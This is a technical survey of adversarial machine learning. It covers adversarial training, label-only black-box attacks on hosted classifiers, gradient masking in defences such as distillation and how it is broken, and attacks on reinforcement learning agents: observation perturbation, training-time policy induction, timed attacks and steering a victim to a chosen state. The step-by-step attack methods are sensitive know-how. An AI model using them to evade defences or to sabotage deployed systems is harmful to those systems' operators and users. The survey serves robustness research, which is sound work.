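The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the allowed region, so a search that climbs one of them could miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended at many different points, but the loss there was nearly always about the same. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that withstands this attack should withstand the others. The search may still have missed isolated higher peaks.

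They then used the attack for training, by solving

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ to each image that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the designer chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change. The training program attacks each batch of images using the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. A classical theorem shows that such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for a deep network, but the loss still fell steadily during training.

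In 2006 Globerson and Roweis had trained spam filters against the most damaging deletion of words, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, which lowered the error rate on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained in this second way with a large ε learned to recognise the changes that the one-step attack makes, and had no resistance to the attack that repeats the step. Training against the stronger attack also needs a larger network, because small ones assigned every image to the same class.

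The table shows the accuracy of their best networks.

| Attack | MNIST (ε = 0.3) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Projected gradient descent on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The MNIST result was a great improvement, because the one-step attack alone reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the network still failed on more than half the altered images, and it was also less accurate on unaltered ones. An ordinary network of the same design classified 95.2 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. With seven attack steps for each update, the training also needed roughly eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

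### Attacking with labels alone

These attacks need the network's gradient, which the operator of an online service keeps secret. The 2013 paper had shown that an attacker can use a surrogate model in place of the target, but it assumed the attacker had data from the same collection as the target's. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumed an attacker with almost no data, who could send images to the target and see only the label it returned.

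The difficulty is choosing which images to send, because the target's labels for random noise gave the surrogate no useful information about real images. The attacker starts with a few real examples, gets the target to label them, and trains a rough surrogate. For each example, the attacker then computes the direction in which the surrogate's score for that label changes fastest, takes a small step that way, and sends the new image to the target. The target's labels for these images show where its decision boundaries lie. Each round doubles the collection, and the attacker retrains the surrogate on all of it. After six rounds, the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate and sends the resulting images to the target.

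Papernot and colleagues tested this on a service called MetaMind, which trained a network on MNIST digits that they had uploaded. They did not know the network's design. It labelled about 95 per cent of ordinary digits correctly. Starting from 150 digits that the network had not trained on, they built a surrogate with 81 per cent accuracy, and the network mislabelled 84 per cent of the adversarial examples made with the surrogate. Another surrogate, which started from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop's trackpad, was only 67 per cent accurate, but 79 per cent of its adversarial examples worked. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96 and 89 per cent of the time.

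The collection that began with the hand-drawn digits grew to 6,400 images. Lowd and Meek's search for the fewest changes had to be repeated for each message, whereas this surrogate can be used for any number of images. But the test favoured the attacker, who needed only to produce any wrong label, could change each pixel by 0.3, and faced a simple task with ten classes. On a traffic sign classifier that the researchers had trained themselves, between 64 and 69 per cent of the examples transferred at the same ε.

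The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), deep networks and logistic regression both served as surrogates for every type of classifier tested except decision trees. Keeping a model's design secret is therefore a weak defence if anyone can query the model.

### Distillation and masked gradients

Defensive distillation was the best-known early defence. The designer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the probabilities that the first assigns to each class. Both networks divide their scores by a large number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. After training, the designer removes this division, which makes the scores much larger. The defence reportedly cut the success rate of known attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness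 of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

Defensive distillation worked by disrupting the attacker's search. If the correct class leads the only other class by 4 points, the network gives it a probability of 0.982, and the slope of that probability is about 0.018 per point. Training at a temperature of 20 raises the lead to 80 points. The probability is then so close to 1 that a computer may round the slope to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiments had seemed safe for the same reason.

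In the same month, Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores again before computing the gradient (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). With two other minor changes, a standard attack then produced their chosen wrong label for 96.4 per cent of MNIST digits, changing 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. They followed this with three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016). They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them. The label-only attack also gets around defences that alter the target's gradient, because it uses the surrogate's gradient, which they leave intact.

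Researchers call this failure gradient masking. The decision boundary stays about where it was, with adversarial examples just beyond it, but the usual methods no longer find them.

### Defences that obscured the gradient

By 2018, researchers knew they had to test new defences against repeated gradient attacks, and many reported that their networks held up. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge, but without a mathematical proof. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were useless to an attacker. The paper identified three causes of such gradients and a way to overcome each.

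- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence processes the image with a step that has no useful slope. Rounding every pixel to one of a few levels is an example. Since the rounded image is close to the original, the attacker runs the defence as normal but pretends, when computing the gradient, that the rounding step does nothing.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter each image at random, for example by resizing it. The gradient for one random choice may not suit the next, so the attacker averages over many.
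- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs the image through a long loop of calculations. The attacker rewrites the problem to search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and can then ignore the loop.

These methods cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0 and 9 per cent, within the budgets their designers had chosen. The seventh kept 55 per cent accuracy on MNIST. Its underlying idea failed completely in theory, but imperfections in how it ran hindered the attack. The two defences that did not obscure gradients both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what they had claimed.

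Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradient.

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

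None of these signs could appear if the gradient attack were working properly. Designers began to use the list to certify defences, assuming that a defence with none of the signs must be sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that defences which add random noise inside the network can obscure gradients without showing the signs. The original paper had warned that the list might not cover every case.

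By 2020, researchers publishing a new defence normally tested it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried such attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks. Designers have little incentive to look hard for an attack that would break their own defence, and even many failed attacks don't rule out a better one that would succeed.

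Some defences do come with a proof. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no change to the image below a certain size can alter it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this size is typically too small to cover every change that people would fail to notice, and labelling so many copies makes the method slow.

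### Progress since 2018

Adversarial training is still the main defence that survives adaptive attacks, and it has improved. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a standard set of strong attacks, with the same budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8 per cent in 2017. Much of the gain came from larger networks and huge numbers of artificially generated training images. Accuracy is still far below that of ordinary networks on unaltered images, which is almost perfect. The gap may never close completely at this budget, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also mislabel about one in ten of the attacked images, and that some of the changes had altered what the tiny pictures seemed to show.

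Measuring such progress requires attacks that work, but many do not, and a defence tested with a poor implementation will look better than it is. In his 2025 keynote, Biggio reported errors in widely used software for projected gradient descent. Some versions found an adversarial example partway through but kept going and returned a later image that failed to fool the model, which counted as a success for the defence. He also described AttackBench, which compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in about 1,000 configurations, because nearly every new attack paper claimed to beat all the others.

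Recent assessments are pessimistic. Biggio saw "still small progress after 20+ years" and attributed this to the difficulty of reliable evaluation. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, also judged progress slow, even on what they call the toy problem of small changes to images. They expect language models to be harder because it is unclear what counts as a successful attack on them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that adversarial training becomes less practical as models grow and protects poorly against kinds of change not used in training. The rise from 46 to 74 per cent makes "small progress" seem a little harsh, though it applies only to tiny images, ten classes and one exact kind of change.

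### Would a real attacker keep the change small?

In early work on evasion, an attacker could make a spam email or malicious PDF look quite different, as long as the email still advertised something and the PDF still ran its exploit. With images, the altered version had to stay within a small distance of the original, written ε. Szegedy and colleagues kept changes small so that the picture would still show the same object and any new label would be a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should ignore differences finer than its sensor can record. The limit did not come from a study of attackers, and papers on defences only later began to treat ε as a description of what an attacker can do.

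Real attackers are often not limited to making small changes to a given image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, was a co-author. An attacker usually does not have to start from an image that someone else has chosen, and often nobody compares the altered image with an original. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Image spam also fits the paper's argument, since spammers covered their pictures in obvious noise and recipients could still read them.

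In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view from an industry perspective. They found that people who attack deployed systems mostly use simple tricks. For instance, phishing pages had evaded a commercial detector through changes such as blurred company logos. Security teams therefore have more urgent worries than adversarial examples. This is good evidence of what attackers do now, but they might turn to gradients if the simple tricks stopped working.

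Researchers usually defend small changes as a minimal test. An attacker who may repaint a stop sign may also change each pixel slightly, so a network that fails the easier test will also fail the harder one. Mądry and colleagues claimed only this much when they called robustness to well-defined attackers a "stepping stone". They chose the l∞ limit as one natural notion of similarity and wanted better ones. A fixed distance also lets laboratories compare results, which was not possible with the varied and informal limits set on spammers.

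The reply holds only if a real attacker can make the small changes too. An attacker who alters a road sign does not control each pixel that reaches the car's network, because distance, angle and light also affect the image, although researchers have since fooled classifiers with stickers on real signs. Such changes are even harder to make to software, because slightly changing every byte of a program would stop it from running. If a malware detector fails the test on its features, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone could build a file with the altered features. A pass is also weak evidence of safety, because a malware author can add as much harmless content as the file format allows, which is far more than the test covers.

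## The first attacks on trained reinforcement learning policies, 2017

By 2017, deep networks not only labeled images but also played Atari games and Go, controlled robots, and had begun to steer cars. In the first half of that year, three groups tested whether adversarial examples also work on networks trained for these kinds of tasks. The broadest study, by Huang and colleagues in February, left the trained policy unchanged and altered its input at every step. This is an observation attack, an evasion attack that changes what an agent perceives but not the true state of the game.

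There was reason to think attacks on agents might fail, because an agent collects its own training data by playing, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed collection of pictures. An agent's random starting weights affect what it does early on, and therefore what it sees and learns. Two policies for the same game could therefore rely on different features of the screen. Huang and colleagues thought that some training algorithms might produce more resistant policies, and that an attack built on one policy might not work on another.

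### The policy's own choice as the label

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which raises the network's loss for the correct label. A Pong screen has no correct label, so they used the policy's preferred action as the label.

1. Feed the observation x to the policy, which gives each action a probability π(a | x).
2. Treat the action with the highest probability, a*, as the "true label".
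3. Compute the cross-entropy loss J = −log π(a* | x), which is close to zero when the policy is almost sure of a* and grows as it becomes less sure.
4. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the input, and change the input so that J rises.
5. Pass the altered observation to the policy, let it act, and start again with the next observation.

The method assumes that the policy plays well. If a* is a mistake, the attack steers the policy away from it and may improve its play. Researchers had already used the same substitution to attack image classifiers without knowing the true labels.

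The deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of agent that Mnih and colleagues trained, needs an extra step. It always picks the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to a pixel shifts the Q-values slightly but almost never alters which one is highest, so the choice itself has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere. The sign method then has no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues solved this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

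π(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(Q(x, b)), summed over all actions b

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25, so the loss is −log 0.41, or about 0.89. To raise the loss, the attacker tries to lower the first Q-value and raise the other two. The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the attack. The agent still plays the action with the highest Q-value, so its choice changes only when another Q-value exceeds the first.

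### Three ways to spend the budget

Huang and colleagues tested the attack with a limit on each of the three usual distances in turn. For an input of d numbers and a loss gradient ∇J, the change η is as follows.

- With an l∞ limit of ε, η = ε sign(∇J), so every number moves by ε.
- With an l2 limit of ε√d, η = ε√d ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂, so each number moves in proportion to its entry in the gradient.
- With an l1 limit of εd, the attacker ranks the numbers by the size of their gradient entries and pushes the top ones as far as they will go, until the budget runs out.

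For an input of three numbers with a loss gradient of (0.3, −0.4, 0) and an ε of 0.1, the l∞ change is (0.1, −0.1, 0) and the l2 change is about (0.10, −0.14, 0). The l1 attacker applies the whole budget to the second number, which gives (0, −0.3, 0) if that number can fall that far. If the loss were linear, the l∞, l2 and l1 changes would raise it by 0.07, 0.087 and 0.12.

The l1 attack does best here because of how Huang and colleagues matched the budgets. At the same ε, any change within the l∞ limit is also within the l2 limit, and any change within the l2 limit is also within the l1 limit. The l1 attacker can therefore make every change available to the other two, and more.

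### Four games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues trained policies for each of the four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN and two other algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how much each update can change the policy. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) trains the policy together with an estimate of the return expected from each state, using many copies of the agent playing at once. Policies trained with TRPO or A3C choose actions at random according to their probabilities, whereas a DQN always takes the action it rates highest.

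All the policies used the network design of Mnih and colleagues. For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80 per cent of the best. Sometimes only one policy met this threshold, as with A3C on Seaquest. Each result is the undiscounted return, averaged over ten runs.

Small changes to the input significantly lowered the return in every game and with every algorithm. In many cases, an l∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. The l1 attack did the most damage at the same ε, often by making large changes to only a few pixels. In one example from Pong, it added a false ball below the real one.

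DQN policies were often the most vulnerable, especially to the l∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues do not explain why. They chose the sign method because it needs little computation, and accepted that a slower attack might succeed more often. The damage they measured is therefore closer to a minimum than a worst case, and the apparent advantage of TRPO and A3C might shrink under a stronger attack. Many defended image classifiers had also looked safe until someone attacked them with repeated steps.

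### Attacking without the victim's network

Huang and colleagues then tested attacks without access to the victim, the trained policy under attack. The attacker trains a separate policy on the same game and uses its gradients to alter the victim's observations. In the first test, across policies, the attacker knows the victim's training algorithm, its settings and the network design, but not the random starting weights. In the second, across algorithms, the attacker also does not know the algorithm or its settings, and might use changes computed on a TRPO policy to attack a DQN policy. Huang and colleagues tried every pairing of their best policies.

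The attack did the most damage when the attacker had full access to the victim, less when the attacker had to use another policy trained by the same algorithm, and least when that policy was trained by a different algorithm. Even then, it significantly lowered the return in most games, particularly at larger values of ε. The transferability that Szegedy and colleagues found in image classifiers therefore also holds for policies that learned from different episodes of play.

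For most games and algorithms, the l1 attack worked nearly as well when transferred between algorithms as it did with full access to the target policy. This may be because a few large changes can imitate objects that any good player has to watch, such as the ball, while the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on one network's weights. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

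They call both tests black-box, but the attackers still know a lot. Both attackers can use the game's emulator without limit, and in practice their policies always had the same network design and the same kind of input as the victim's. Biggio and Roli would class both attacks as grey-box. Unlike the label-only attacker of Papernot and colleagues, these attackers don't send the victim any test queries, but they must intercept every observation, compute a change and pass on the altered version before the victim acts.

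### A change too small for the screen

Huang and colleagues point out that a change of 0.001 per pixel is lost in conversion to 8 bits. The change is only about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels. An attacker therefore cannot deliver it through the game's display or an ordinary 8-bit camera, and must add it to the network's input after the software has converted the frames to decimal numbers.

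In the ImageNet example by Goodfellow and colleagues, the change was about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. An even smaller change works against the policies, which is good evidence that they are fragile. But only an unusual attacker could make such a change, one who can write to memory just before the network reads it. That attacker may also be able to replace the chosen action, which would be simpler and more reliable.

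The attack can also alter the same image in four different ways. The policy's input consists of the last four images, so each image stays in the input for four decisions, and the attack computes a new change to the whole input each time. An attacker who tampers with the screen or the camera can alter each image only once, before the agent stores it.

Based on earlier work that fooled image classifiers with physical objects, Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy. They tested their attacks only in the emulator.

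### Attacking an agent while it learns

A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, had attacked a DQN that was still learning to play Pong. The attacker wants the victim to learn a policy that the attacker has chosen, and can slightly alter the pixels the victim sees but cannot change the score. The attacker knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the victim updates part of its training software, but not the victim's weights or exact network design.

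The attack takes advantage of how a DQN learns. After each action, training moves the Q-value of that action towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which training replaces at regular intervals. An attacker who alters the image of s′ can change which next action Q̂ gives the highest value, and therefore what the victim learns.

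1. Before the victim starts training, train a separate DQN on the opposite of the game's score, so that it learns to lose. Also set up a replica of the victim with random weights.
2. Each time the game reaches a new state, look up the action that the losing policy would take there.
3. Use the replica to find a small change to the image that makes this action look best.
4. Train the replica on the altered image and pass the same image to the victim.

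The replica is a surrogate model that learns alongside its target. This is a poisoning attack because the altered images become part of the target's training data, although the attacker makes each image with a method designed for evasion.

Before trying the full attack, Behzadan and Munir tested single observations. They saved copies of a DQN at intervals during training and tried to make each one prefer a randomly chosen wrong action on 100 observations from its memory. A method that changes only the most influential pixels succeeded every time. The fast gradient sign method's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations of training. More than 70 per cent of the changes from either method also affected a second network, but this was an easier test of transfer than Huang and colleagues' because both networks had learned from the same stored experience.

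In the full attack, the victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked DQN, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), which describes the same attack, reports that the average reward deviated from normal after 12 epochs, or rounds of training.

Behzadan and Munir took this as confirmation that an attacker can induce a policy, but the evidence for that is incomplete. The attack continued throughout the experiment, so the victim may have learned to lose, or the altered images may have misled it at each move. Letting the trained victim play on unaltered screens would have helped separate these explanations, but they report no such test. Their normal agent was also a modest player, winning only 51 per cent of the time against a simple computer opponent after about 1.5 million training steps.

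### Computed changes against random noise

Neither study tested whether random changes of similar size would do as much harm. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) made that comparison on Pong. They trained an A3C agent until it played as well as possible, then altered every frame with either the fast gradient sign method or random noise. For the noise, they drew a random number between 0 and a limit β for each pixel.

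Noise with β up to 0.02 had little effect on the agent, while noise with β of 0.05 or more made it play much worse. The gradient attack succeeded at far lower levels. Kos and Song tested it at ε = 0.001 and 0.005, a fiftieth and a tenth of the level at which noise began to do serious harm. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar contrast in image classifiers. The direction of a change to the agent's picture therefore matters far more than its size.

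The noise was an imperfect match for the attack because all its values were positive, so it could only shift pixels one way, whereas the sign method moves some up and others down. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a closer match in their work on classifiers, adding or subtracting ε at random. Kos and Song also tested only one game and one algorithm. Still, the gap was so wide that a better-matched test would probably have led to the same conclusion.

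### How much came from Biggio

Like these attacks on policies, the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues leaves the trained system unchanged, limits the size of the change to the input, follows a gradient, and uses a surrogate when the attacker cannot access the target. However, the papers themselves do not show that Biggio's work motivated the attacks on reinforcement learning.

In one sentence of their related work section, Huang and colleagues cite Biggio's 2013 paper as an example of attacks that manipulate a system's inputs when it makes predictions, and his 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines as an example of attacks on training data. They also cite the 2006 taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues for the field as a whole. They do not return to any of these works when they describe their method, and the word "evasion" appears only in their reference list, in the title of the 2013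 paper.

Their method drew on earlier research on deep networks: adversarial examples and transferability from Szegedy and colleagues, the gradient calculation from Goodfellow and colleagues, and the black-box setting from Papernot and colleagues. Goodfellow and Papernot also co-wrote the new paper. Its stated motivation was that image classifiers had proved vulnerable to small changes in their input, and that policies are neural networks too.

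The other two studies, by Behzadan and Munir (22 references) and Kos and Song (four references), do not cite Biggio. Neither does the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. Biggio's work therefore did not motivate these attacks. Huang and colleagues took the distinction between attacks on training and attacks on a finished system from Biggio and the earlier security research, but they got their technique and their reasons for using it elsewhere.

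Huang and colleagues also took their reason for limiting the attacker from work on images. They describe the limit as a way to make changes less noticeable to a human observer, not as a measure of the attacker's effort. This reason makes less sense for an agent that plays on its own, because there may be no one watching.

In *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, a survey of attacks on deep reinforcement learning, Behzadan and Munir (2018) use Biggio's terms "evasion" and "poisoning" and cite him for both. They claim that their 2017 paper was the first report on vulnerabilities at test time, whereas Huang and colleagues claim to be the first to attack an agent in operation with adversarial examples. Behzadan and Munir were the first to show that a small change can alter a DQN's choice on a single observation, while Huang and colleagues were the first of the two groups to measure how much return a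 fully trained policy loses under attack. The survey lists Kos and Song's work under attacks on training, although they attacked an agent that had already learned to play.

### When a wrong action costs nothing

Some wrong actions reduce an agent's return more than others, but the attack by Huang and colleagues does not take this into account. It treats each observation separately and maximises a loss that includes no rewards or later time steps.

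It also treats every action except the preferred one as equally wrong. In the earlier example with Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the second action needs the smallest increase to overtake the first. If the Q-values are accurate, switching to it lowers the agent's expected return by only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the third. The attack therefore tends to change the agent's action most easily when two actions are almost equally good, and the change then does the least harm.

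An attack can change the agent's action without changing what happens in the game. Kos and Song note that Pong's six actions have only three effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down and leaving it where it is. To see how often the agent's choice changed, they mapped its most common action for many small alterations of a single frame. The map was a patchwork of different actions and remained fragmented after they merged those with the same effect, so small changes to the input could also alter the paddle's movement.

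Huang and colleagues' attack could still do great damage because it altered every observation. Even if most of the wrong moves were harmless, some would come just as the ball reached the paddle. Kos and Song's attack was not very effective when it altered only every tenth frame.

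## Attacks planned over time, 2017 to 2026

Huang and colleagues' attack treats each observation separately, so it needlessly alters observations at unimportant moments. It can also miss the worst outcome, because a move that looks harmless may lead to disaster several steps later. In 2017, two groups worked out how to choose when to attack, and one also steered the victim towards a situation the attacker had chosen. From 2020, researchers treated the attacker's task as a reinforcement learning problem and trained attackers to solve it.

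### Choosing when to attack

Kos and Song timed their attack with the value function V(s), the estimate of future return that A3C trains alongside the policy. In Pong, the estimate rises when the agent is close to winning a point. Kos and Song applied the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.001 only when the value of the unaltered frame exceeded 1.4. This altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode.

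They also tried computing a new change only every tenth frame and adding the same change to the frames in between. This did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. It requires less computation, but the attacker still needs access to every frame in order to alter it.

A high value is an imperfect sign of a good moment to attack. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the value is high but the agent's next move no longer matters. The value may be low when the agent is about to lose a point and only one move can save it, which is when an attacker would want to interfere.

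Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead looked at how much the agent's choice seems to matter. They first wrote the problem down in full. In an episode of L steps, the attacker picks a change for each observation and a switch bₜ, which is 1 if the attacker uses that change and 0 if not:

minimise the expected return, subject to b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

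Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may interfere with. There are 2^L ways to set the switches, and each altered observation can affect all the later ones, so Lin and colleagues replaced the exact problem with a simple rule. They measured the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions,

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

and attacked only when the gap reached a threshold β. For a DQN, they turned the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, as Huang and colleagues had done. In the earlier example, Q-values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 gave probabilities of 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25, so the gap is 0.16. If the third Q-value were −1, the probabilities would be 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, and the gap would be 0.44. With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker would leave the first observation alone and alter the second.

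At the chosen time steps, the attack tries to make the agent take the action its policy ranks lowest. Lin and colleagues used the method Carlini and Wagner had developed for image classifiers, with that action as the target label. They stopped the search once no pixel changed by more than 0.007, just under two of the 255 brightness steps.

They tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. In one Pong episode, a change at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, but a change at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score.

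Lin and colleagues wanted fewer attacks mainly because a victim might notice constant interference, but they did not test the attack against a detector. Attacking a quarter of an episode would still mean altering more than 300 frames in Kos and Song's Pong episodes, which lasted about 1,250 frames. The rule is also rough, since it measures how strongly a policy prefers an action, not how much harm a mistake would do. Training can make a policy choose one action almost every time even if the next best is nearly as good.

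### Steering the victim to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second method, the "enchanting" attack, is meant to bring the victim to a particular state after H steps. An attacker might use it to drive a car into a chosen obstacle. The attack requires a plan, because the attacker has to know which actions lead to that state.

1. Beforehand, train a network on video of the game to predict what the screen will look like after a given sequence of actions.
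2. At the current state, sample 2,000 random sequences of H actions and predict the final screen for each.
3. Keep the 400 sequences whose predicted screens are closest to the target, sample new sequences that resemble them, and repeat. After a few rounds, take the best sequence as the plan.
4. Alter the victim's observation so that it takes the first action in the plan.
5. When the game reaches its next state, make a new plan from there, in case the last change failed or the prediction was wrong.

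The prediction network needs no information about the victim, but the fourth step does, because it uses the gradient of the victim's own network.

To choose targets fairly, Lin and colleagues saved the game at one of ten points in an episode, made a random sequence of moves and recorded the screen they reached. They then restored the saved game and tried to lead the victim to the same screen. In three of the five games, more than 70 per cent of attacks of up to about 40 steps succeeded. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random and the network's predictions were less accurate.

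These success rates measure control over the victim more than harm to it, because the targets were not chosen to be dangerous. Some targets may also have been easy to reach, since a few random moves often make little difference to how a game looks. Lin and colleagues do not report how often an agent would have ended up equally close to the target without an attack.

### The most harmful action now and the most harmful overall

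The enchanting attack needs a target state, so an attacker who only wants the lowest possible return has to work out which states to steer the victim towards. Suppose the victim would normally choose action a, but the attacker can make it choose b or c instead.

| Action | Reward now | Rewards later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (no attack) | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| c | 3 | −10 | −7 |

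An attacker who considers only the present step forces b, which reduces the victim's reward by 3. Forcing c doesn't reduce the reward now but reduces it by 20 later. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that do not plan ahead "myopic".

Q-values only partly solve this problem, because they include later rewards but assume that the victim plays well from the next step on. The Q-values of the three actions would be 13, 10 and −7, so an attacker who always aims for the lowest one would choose c. But suppose c leads to the edge of a cliff, where the victim can step back and still earn 10, or step off and lose 10. The Q-value of c is then 13, the same as that of a, so forcing the victim to take c seems to gain the attacker nothing. To see that c is useful, the attacker has to plan a second attack at the edge.

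Sun and colleagues sorted the existing rules of thumb into four types and proved that each can miss the strongest attack in some environments. To find the strongest attack reliably, an attacker must consider their own later moves as well as the victim's.

### A decision process with an attacker in it

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process.

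- The adversary is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false observation ν(s). The victim picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment moves on from s.
- The allowed set B(s) contains every observation that the adversary may show when the true state is s. It plays the part of the perturbation budget and usually consists of everything within a distance ε of s.

The standard model of an agent with unreliable sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, fixes the probability of each false reading in advance. The adversary here can instead choose whichever reading is worst for the agent's current policy.

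For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the return the victim can expect from state s under the strongest adversary. It satisfies a modified Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, so the probability of the next state and the reward R both depend on the true state. The minimum means that the adversary chooses the allowed observation with the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted later value. Because V(s′) on the right is also a worst-case value, the equation accounts for future attacks.

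In the cliff example, ignoring discounting, the attacker works backwards from the edge. The two outcomes there are 10 and −10, so the edge's worst-case value is −10. At the first step, a gives 3 + 10 = 13, b gives 0 + 10 = 10 and c gives 3 − 10 = −7, so the attacker forces c. In a larger problem, the attacker starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues proved that this always converges to the true worst-case values.

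They assumed that the adversary always shows the same false observation in the same state. Most of the earlier attacks fit this assumption, but those limited to a certain number of uses per episode do not, because the attacker has to remember how many are left. To include Lin and colleagues' limit Γ, a designer would have to add the number of remaining attacks to the state.

### The attacker's own learning problem

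Zhang and colleagues treat a victim with a fixed policy as part of the environment, which makes the adversary's problem an ordinary Markov decision process.

| | The victim's problem | The adversary's problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | The true state s | The same |
| Action | A move a | A false observation ŝ from B(s) |
| Reward | r | −r |
| Next state | The environment responds to a | The victim chooses a after seeing ŝ, then the environment responds |

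The construction also penalizes the adversary heavily for any observation outside B(s), so the best solution never uses one. Standard results then guarantee that some deterministic adversary is the strongest from every starting state. Any algorithm that can train a game-playing agent can therefore also train an adversary to make that agent lose.

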